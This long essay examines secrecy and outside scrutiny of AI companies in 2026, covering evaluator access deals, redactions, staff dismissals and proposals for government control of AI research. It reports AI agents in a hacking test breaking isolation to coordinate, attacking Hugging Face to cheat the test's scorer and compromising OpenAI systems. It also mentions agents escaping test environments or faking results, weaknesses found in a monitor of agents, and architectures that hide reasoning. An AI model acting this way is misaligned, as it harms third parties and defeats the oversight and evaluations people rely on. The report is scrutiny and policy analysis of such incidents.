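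The Yang–Mills proof had a problem of this kind. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A commenter on the blog warned that a very complicated construction might turn out to describe particles that do not interact at all. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* traces the proof to techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

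These findings support having experts examine a proof, but they do not show that everyone else had to wait. Five people can check a public manuscript as well as a private one, and others might find mistakes they miss. The committee members said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. They compared the delay to the few days the preprint server arXiv takes to look over new submissions. A reader of the same blog answered that arXiv does not publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the text, which was in effect what had happened here.

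The critics' best evidence came after the release. OpenAI had also claimed a rigorous construction of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the blogger, who writes on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the construction has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles mass. Anyone with the manuscript could check this, but for a month only a small group had it, so OpenAI's claim went largely unchallenged. The blogger also rejects the claim to have solved half of the prize problem. The committee has the stronger case on that point, because it ran specific tests and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, helped write the official description of the problem.

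Douglas and Gross's committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it conceded that the group applying such a rule should not also set it, and that physicists had not yet discussed the question openly. Until they do, the committee will immediately release whatever it receives and mark it as unassessed. Gregory Breit's committee had also set its own rules in 1940, but the authors whose papers it held back agreed with the purpose and were waiting for credit. In 2026, most of the people who wanted the proof published were not its authors.

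The dispute has also made some academics more secretive. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said that OpenAI's results had wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career researchers. Tom's Hardware reports that others feared they had helped the model by typing their ideas into AI tools, and Buckmaster suggested that they might now talk less about their work in public. At an invitation-only physics workshop in Santa Barbara that autumn, some panels were for academics only. According to *Getting Access*, another post by the same blogger, many participants thought that people connected with the AI companies would take ideas described in front of them and develop them with better models than a university could use. His account is second-hand, but if it is accurate, university physicists had begun to keep secrets from companies for the same reason that companies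 keep them from each other.

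## Outside scrutiny of AI companies in 2026

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's proofs once the company released them. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a company's AI systems are safe, because much of the evidence lies in unreleased models, training methods and internal records. The companies see some value in outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let small groups of researchers see some of their secrets, and then had to settle how much those researchers could make public.

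Many of these researchers came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though the companies have let it use their models for free.

### Six days at OpenAI

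In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability found a way to communicate, although the test should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An agreement of 29 July limited them to seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would help. They could examine events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said publicly that agents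 went on compromising its own systems after that date. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not judge how likely another one was.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. This sample probably contains a disproportionate number of attackers, and so exaggerates how readily agents joined in. The investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

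The extra data let the investigators estimate that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined the attack. It also let them correct a mistake that a report written after two days would probably have contained. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in the agents' plans, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

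However, the investigators had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves, and they could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found less reliable than human researchers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident.

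OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty of these quotations in the public version, so the rest are paraphrased. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, and they praise OpenAI for sharing so much.

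To their credit, they also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages this worry softened. Investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be tactful even if the company edits nothing.

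These terms were still better than those METR had accepted two months earlier. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post.

### The dispute over publication

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

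In private, the companies asked for more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second company at the same time.

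Both precautions would protect secrets, but they would make the evaluators less useful. An employee is unlikely to criticise a safety decision while a colleague sits in taking notes. And evaluators who can enter only one company cannot easily say whether its practices are worse than its rivals'. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, had drawn on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same few weeks.

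Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It said it kept the right to approve reports by new firms until they had built a working relationship with it. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

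These replies do not solve the main problem. A company that can remove anything confidential from a report, and also decides what counts as confidential, can keep findings out without having to approve the whole report. A contract that Reuters saw barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. On 14 October METR added more specific requests. It wanted to interview staff in private, publish on time, and tell readers what it had not seen or could not print.

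### METR inside Anthropic

The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that met several of these demands. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

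No other evaluator has terms as good as METR's. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will see less but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators can earn more freedom by gaining Anthropic's trust, so new ones have a reason to avoid annoying the company.

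UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank inspectors represent a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose a different one. Anthropic chose METR and offered the access voluntarily.

METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or a model's architecture (its internal design). The last exclusion matters most for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to find out what a model was doing. Investigators relied on this written reasoning to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. A different architecture might let a model reason for longer while writing down less, which could make it more capable but harder to monitor. METR can test whether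 a finished model's written reasoning is informative, but it will struggle to warn anyone about the next design without seeing it.

### What Anthropic redacted

A METR report of 5 November shows more clearly what can be lost through redaction. It came from an earlier arrangement, under which Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. By one comparison, the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. METR thought much of the speedup came from AI's contribution to the research.

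Scripps News reports that redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions also covered some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, and the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers need that analysis more than any other part to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

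Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said explaining the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

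McCandlish may well be right about the roadmap. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to make the same cuts, so outsiders will find his argument as hard to test as OpenAI's reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4 or Teller's claims for the X-ray laser.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside researchers also learn a lot from ordinary conversations with company staff. Those conversations became riskier in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports both sides' accounts.

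On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". The company opened an investigation into the leak, and later that month its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. Some of the three had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal and had set them to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

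OpenAI says the employees it fired broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The company had not approved the use of Signal, but says this was not the only reason for the firings.

The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt also denies leaking. Korbak had a legitimate reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, because OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says he removed company secrets from the proposal first and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

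Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about how to communicate without revealing a secret. Outsiders cannot judge between them because the messages are gone and the disputed information is confidential.

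Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. It would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right, because employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an outside researcher and could not tell exactly which act the company had objected to. Scientists who read the charges against Oppenheimer in 1954 faced a similar uncertainty.

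Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by encouraging employees to share information with METR, apart from listed exceptions, as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed assessment agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four research groups that study AI models for safety risks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. OpenAI promised the groups some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs.

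| Assessment | Staff and time | Main limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | 3 people, 6 days | Data that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact anything not public |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview | Redaction of confidential information; staff statements need confirmation |
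| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Only models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved | No results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms give it real access but leave OpenAI a good deal of control. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. An employee interview can point Apollo towards a problem, but Apollo cannot publish what the employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees also know that OpenAI chose who would be present at the interview.

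METR will study misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged that this study was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

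Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026, a one-page document that calls for independent evaluation without saying how it should work. The three fired researchers say the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. They seem to be right, because he promised access like an employee's, and employees can read internal messages and talk to any colleague they like.

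Thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This omission is hard to justify as protection for trade secrets, because learning that OpenAI had skipped a required test would be of little use to a competitor but important to the public.

In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, after only three weeks of trying to defeat it. OpenAI redacted some of what METR wrote about the weaknesses. The reason for secrecy is stronger here, because an exact description of a weakness could help someone exploit it before OpenAI fixes it.

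### What employees may say

An employee who sees a danger may want to speak up before an evaluator asks about it. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal secrets, and some companies have also used *non-disparagement agreements*, which forbid criticism even when it relies only on public facts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after reporters revealed it. Such agreements protect the employer's reputation, so the usual arguments for protecting trade secrets do not justify them.

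In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies asked for a wider right to warn. In a letter published by Quartz and endorsed by Hinton, they called on companies to give up agreements that restrict such warnings and to let staff take concerns to the board, regulators, an independent expert group or the public. According to The Decoder's summary, these warnings were to leave trade secrets properly protected. But the employees also asked companies not to retaliate against people who had shared confidential information about risks after other steps had failed, evidently because some warnings make no sense without such information.

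The law offers narrower protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

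A 2016 federal trade secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Building a model whose reasoning nobody can read may be dangerous without being illegal. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act.

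Neither American law was designed to cover conversations with researchers at METR or Redwood. An employee who thinks an evaluator has overlooked something still needs the company's permission to tell the evaluator, or has to take the matter to an official who may know much less about AI.

### When the risk is the secret

The public loses more to secrecy when the facts it needs would also help a company's competitors. OpenAI could let investigators describe what its agents did to Hugging Face without revealing how to train a better model, but Anthropic could not explain why its research had sped up without helping its rivals. When publishing the evidence would help competitors, evaluators can examine it and publish only their conclusion, and readers have to decide whether to believe them.

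Readers have more reason to believe evaluators who can say when a redaction matters. The Hugging Face investigators reported that no important information had been redacted without notice. If METR also tells readers when it has had to leave out something important, as it seems to have done in November, its reassurances are more credible. The right to dispute redactions in public also adds credibility and gives Anthropic a reason to redact less, though readers still cannot learn what is missing.

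A second evaluator could check METR's work without publication if it saw the same evidence. The two American weapons laboratories reviewed each other's designs this way. An evaluator that the company did not choose would be a better check, because two that it chose may both share its assumptions or both be reluctant to lose access.

According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved and analysing training data. By the time it made the proposal, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The proposed access would fix the largest gaps in what investigators could do during their six days at OpenAI, when they could not run the main model or ask how training had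 produced its behaviour. It would not settle how much investigators could publish afterwards.

Under the proposal that Balesni and Greenblatt supported, companies would instead agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. If they all complied, evaluators would have less reason to worry about secret architectures. But a company that broke the agreement could gain an advantage over the others, much as a laboratory that published first would have in 1939, so each would want proof that its rivals were complying. Evaluators could not easily provide that proof without access to the companies' architectures.

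All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If a law required access, a company could no longer punish evaluators for a critical report by refusing to invite them back, which would remove much of the pressure on them. Legislators would still have to specify who may see a model's architecture or training method, and who decides what the public can read about it.

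## Proposals for government secrecy over AI research

American AI companies still decide for themselves which of their research to keep secret. Several proposals would give the government a say. Some supporters want to stop China from catching up with American companies. Others want to stop everyone, including American companies, from building more powerful AI until someone knows how to make it safe.

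### Aschenbrenner's case for a lock-down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese spying, made the best-known case for government secrecy in 2024, after OpenAI fired him. In his essay series Situational Awareness, he argued that by about 2027 companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to follow soon after and to decide military competition between states.

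Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and training methods. He most feared that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself and use it to catch up at once. A stolen GPT-4 would not have helped China much in 2024, but he thought companies had to start work on secure data centres immediately because they would take years to build.

He considered the methods more urgent. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much computing, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He guessed that American limits on chip exports raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, so a year's worth of leaked methods could cancel the effect of those limits.

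Aschenbrenner thought only a government could provide enough security, because it can vet staff intensively and threaten to imprison people who leak. He wanted data centres to be cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases. All research staff would work in SCIFs, the sealed rooms where American officials read highly classified papers. Staff would need clearances, be strictly limited to the information their own work required, and have less freedom to leave.

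These rules would slow research down. Aschenbrenner argued that a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, but if every American company accepts it, the country keeps 90 per cent of its speed and stops giving its results away. This is a strong argument if China depends on stolen methods. China's lag is then the time a secret takes to leak, and the slowdown is worthwhile if it makes secrets last more than about 11 per cent longer. But Chinese companies also do their own research. If they could match the Americans' original speed without stealing anything, the same slowdown would shrink the American lead by about five weeks every year. The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the experience of Los Alamos suggests that strict compartments can slow research much more.

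Aschenbrenner predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that reasoned step by step, about four months after OpenAI first released one. That timing is consistent with a leak, independent discovery, or the distillation that OpenAI alleged. Aschenbrenner also claimed that Fermi's silence about graphite doomed the German bomb, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

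Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (both quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Both statements are about speed, and a crash programme does not have to be secret, as the public US moon programme showed.

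### Weights, methods and whole programmes

RAND, a research institute that often advises the American government, has defined five levels of security for AI model weights, which AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateur hackers, and the higher levels are meant for attackers with more skill, focus and money. SL5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's best intelligence services, which might assign more than 1,000 people to it for years. Such a service could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery and study a building's power use while its hackers attacked the network.

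Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not require a whole company to work in a SCIF, because most of the work does not need direct access to the full model's weights. Aschenbrenner wanted all researchers in SCIFs because he also wanted to protect what they knew. That knowledge is harder to protect than a file of several terabytes, because a researcher can explain a new method to a rival in a short conversation.

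Aschenbrenner still thought companies could protect their methods. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and noted that some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an hour's conversation could reveal them. But a trading firm does not have to show its strategy to customers. Nevo says nobody knows a reliable way to connect a model to the internet without letting attackers extract sensitive information from it. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries.

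| What the government would protect | Whom it would have to restrict | How the secret could get out | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The few people who can read the file | Theft, or extraction through public use | Probably not protected speech |
| Training methods | Everyone who knows them | Conversation, job changes, publication or rediscovery | Probably protected speech |
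| A whole programme | Staff, suppliers and their families | Missing researchers, chip purchases and large buildings | The government can classify its own work |

### Could Congress make AI research secret from creation?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), one of them from MIRI, examine whether Congress could make AI research secret from the moment it is created, as it did with nuclear weapons information. They conclude that this would take a new law, which would be hard to defend in court.

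A president could not easily classify private AI research without Congress. The Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that allows an agency to classify such research. President Biden based parts of his 2023 order on AI on the Defense Production Act, but that act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to suppress information.

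The larger obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a *prior restraint*, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher's test, whether publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", comes from an opinion in that case.

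According to Mark and Scher, only one court has ruled directly on information that is secret from creation, and it sided with the government. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin stopped publication, reasoning that such destructive information could endanger life itself and so end free speech. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article.

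The case settled very little, because no higher court decided whether the judge was right and other courts do not have to follow his ruling. It also showed that an order against a single publisher can do little once other people know the secret.

The government would find it harder to make its case over AI. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that no AI had demonstrated comparable destruction. A government lawyer could now cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But a paper on training methods is several steps removed from any particular attack, so the government would still struggle to show that its harm was direct or immediate.

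Weights may be legally easier to restrict than methods. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program. The courts treated his source code, which programmers can read, as speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. The decision does not bind other courts, but Mark and Scher expect judges to see weights as more like object code and training algorithms as more like source code. If so, the methods that Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep secret would have the strongest constitutional protection.

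Enforcement would also be difficult. Prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets at a trial, so officials often punish leaks administratively instead, such as by revoking the leaker's security clearance. They couldn't do this to an outsider who has no clearance. Officials would need to keep redefining which research was secret, and a definition could be out of date before it took effect, because ordinary rulemaking includes two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a period for public comment. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps.

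Starting a secret government-run AI project would be legally simpler than silencing a professor who had never agreed to join one. Officials can already classify work that the government owns or controls, and the project's staff would accept secrecy as a condition of employment. Reagan's NSDD-189 also lets agencies classify research they pay for.

### Review as a way to stop research

Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote the legal study, has also examined prepublication review, but for the opposite purpose to Aschenbrenner's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence until people can do it safely. Limits on chips would not be enough, because better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. The agreement would therefore ban some research and monitor related work. Scher does not try to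 specify which research should be banned.

Scher lists 28 ways governments could check that others were complying, including review before publication. AI companies, and researchers whose permitted work resembles the banned kind, would send their results to an authority before publishing. Its staff, perhaps with automated tools, would check whether the work broke the rules. He cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for this review. Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance, and auditors could work inside companies full time.

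Those laws keep discoveries from rivals so that the home country can use them. Gregory Breit's committee likewise passed papers withheld from publication to American physicists who needed them. But under Scher's scheme, nobody is supposed to use a banned result. Countries would also have to open laboratories to international inspectors, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to keep foreigners out.

The review would mostly catch people trying to follow the rules, since someone running a secret project would not submit a paper about it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and spies would be the best way to find such projects. He cites a study of the methods behind two well-known models, which found that about half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight advanced AI chips provide. Nobody could reliably detect every group of chips that small. But some of the most important ideas can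 be shown to work only in large experiments, so inspectors could look for new methods in large data centres.

Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. He guesses that a legal ban would cut the total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The guess also assumes that people do most of the research, and anyone with a capable model and some hidden chips could eventually continue it without them.

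Review could also deprive inspectors of evidence. Scher suggests that inspectors search published papers for signs of banned work, and Soviet officials learned something during the war by noticing which scientists had stopped publishing in American journals. If every paper in a field needed permission, inspectors could learn much less from a scientist's sudden stop in publishing.

Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. American researchers could also challenge a compulsory system as a prior restraint. The voluntary review that cryptographers accepted in 1981 avoided that problem, but anyone could ignore the review.

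### How AI differs from the bomb

Gibbons accepts one part of the nuclear comparison, that a single person can have too much power. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI models are released for public use, and she expects the harm to come later, when people use widely available models for attacks or fraud. A secrecy system designed to stop foreign spies would not prevent customers from misusing a model the company has chosen to sell.

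A model's weights are much easier to copy than a bomb. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, according to Ord, and separating uranium about 60 per cent. A spy who stole the bomb's design still needed plants to make the material. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the expensive part and needs only enough chips to run the model. On this point, Aschenbrenner's case is stronger than the historical case for protecting bomb designs.

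Private ownership makes AI secrets harder to protect. The army built Los Alamos to serve only the government, and dissatisfied physicists had no rival American bomb company to join. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup. Vetting could exclude many others. By one count, nearly half of the top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a background check can take months or years. The Manhattan Project also relied heavily on foreigners, including Fermi and Bethe, but also Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

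AI also has more capable teams working on it than the atomic bomb did. All five major powers of the Second World War looked into the bomb, but only the United States fully committed to building it. Several American companies and several Chinese ones now train advanced models, so even if one company guards a method perfectly, another may discover it. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, by Nathan Lambert, adds that the bomb was a clear goal and that inspectors can detect radiation from nuclear material. The goal of AI research is less precisely defined, and much of the work looks like ordinary computing.

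Safety findings are the strongest reason for openness. At Oak Ridge and Chernobyl, staff ran dangerous plants without safety information that people elsewhere already had. If one AI company finds that a training method makes models deceptive, every other company that uses the method, including Chinese companies, needs to know. But explaining the danger may require describing the method.

Lambert writes that results also become harder to check as companies stop publishing. AI researchers come to trust a method when other teams try it and get similar results. Each remaining paper gets less of this testing, so an unclear sentence from a leading company can misdirect a lot of spending.

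Advocates of secrecy can answer part of this objection. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would let American companies pause for, say, six months to work on safety, but that with a lead of one or two months they would have to race. A government could also circulate warnings among cleared staff at different companies. However, the companies would have to be willing to pause, and researchers at universities or in other countries would not receive the warnings.

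### How long secrets last

Ord thinks such a lead would be short. He estimates that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the American and British bomb programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. By a Soviet estimate, the spies obtained 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord expects ideas to leak from AI projects at a similar rate, even if the projects are as secure as Los Alamos was. Lambert reports that people in closed AI laboratories thought most of their ideas reached outsiders within 18 months.

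Both figures are rough. At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimates, keeping a method secret for two years gives a lead worth ten times as much computing, while keeping it secret for two months gives a lead worth only about 20 per cent more. If methods usually leak after closer to two months than two years, strict rules will protect much less than he hoped.

Ord admits that the Soviet Union may have been unusually good at spying, since it could recruit people who believed in communism. Similarly, some AI researchers might leak because they believe in open technology. He concludes that companies should work on safety alongside capability, because a developer who leaves safety until the end may have almost no lead left in which to work on it.

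One of the most valuable atomic secrets was that a bomb was possible. Governments were reluctant to spend huge sums on a weapon that might never work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt for the Soviet Union. An AI company reveals the equivalent secret whenever it shows what a new model can do, which most companies have to do to sell the model.

Secrecy can also draw attention to what it hides. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that reactors could "poison" themselves by producing substances that suppress the reaction. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the problem was important.

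### Racing against nobody

Secrecy can also keep people in a race after their rival has dropped out. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he left Los Alamos. The authorities made him keep his reasons to himself, so his departure did not prompt his colleagues to reconsider their own reasons for working on the bomb.

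Something similar happened with missiles. In 1958 secret American estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks to prevent a surprise attack. He later wrote that a 1961 estimate put the Soviet number at four, compared with about 40 American missiles. Officials gave the corrected estimate an even higher classification than the earlier ones. Ellsberg came to blame his clearances for making him trust secret estimates too much, an error much like the one Simmel described.

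These cases do not show that openness would have prevented the mistakes. Germany and the Soviet Union were hiding the relevant facts, and publishing American research would not have revealed them, though better spying might have. But secrecy at home made it harder for critics to challenge the estimates and for people who learned the truth to spread it.

Advocates can fairly reply that China is visibly competing in AI. Outsiders know this partly because Chinese companies release models that anyone can test. If China responded to American secrecy by hiding its own work, American officials would have to rely more on secret estimates and could more easily repeat the mistake of 1958.

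### What the US government had decided by December 2026

The government's strongest action in 2026 restricted access to finished models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе*, a Russian report that draws on AFP, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to withdraw a leading AI model. The government later let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. OpenAI agreed to let the government vet each customer for its next model, GPT-5.6. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared such models' abilities to digital nuclear weapons.

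Critics called the measure licensing in practice. Antipov doubted that it would improve security much, because a Chinese company had just released a strong model of its own. The measure did not stop Anthropic's researchers from publishing a paper or talking to colleagues elsewhere.

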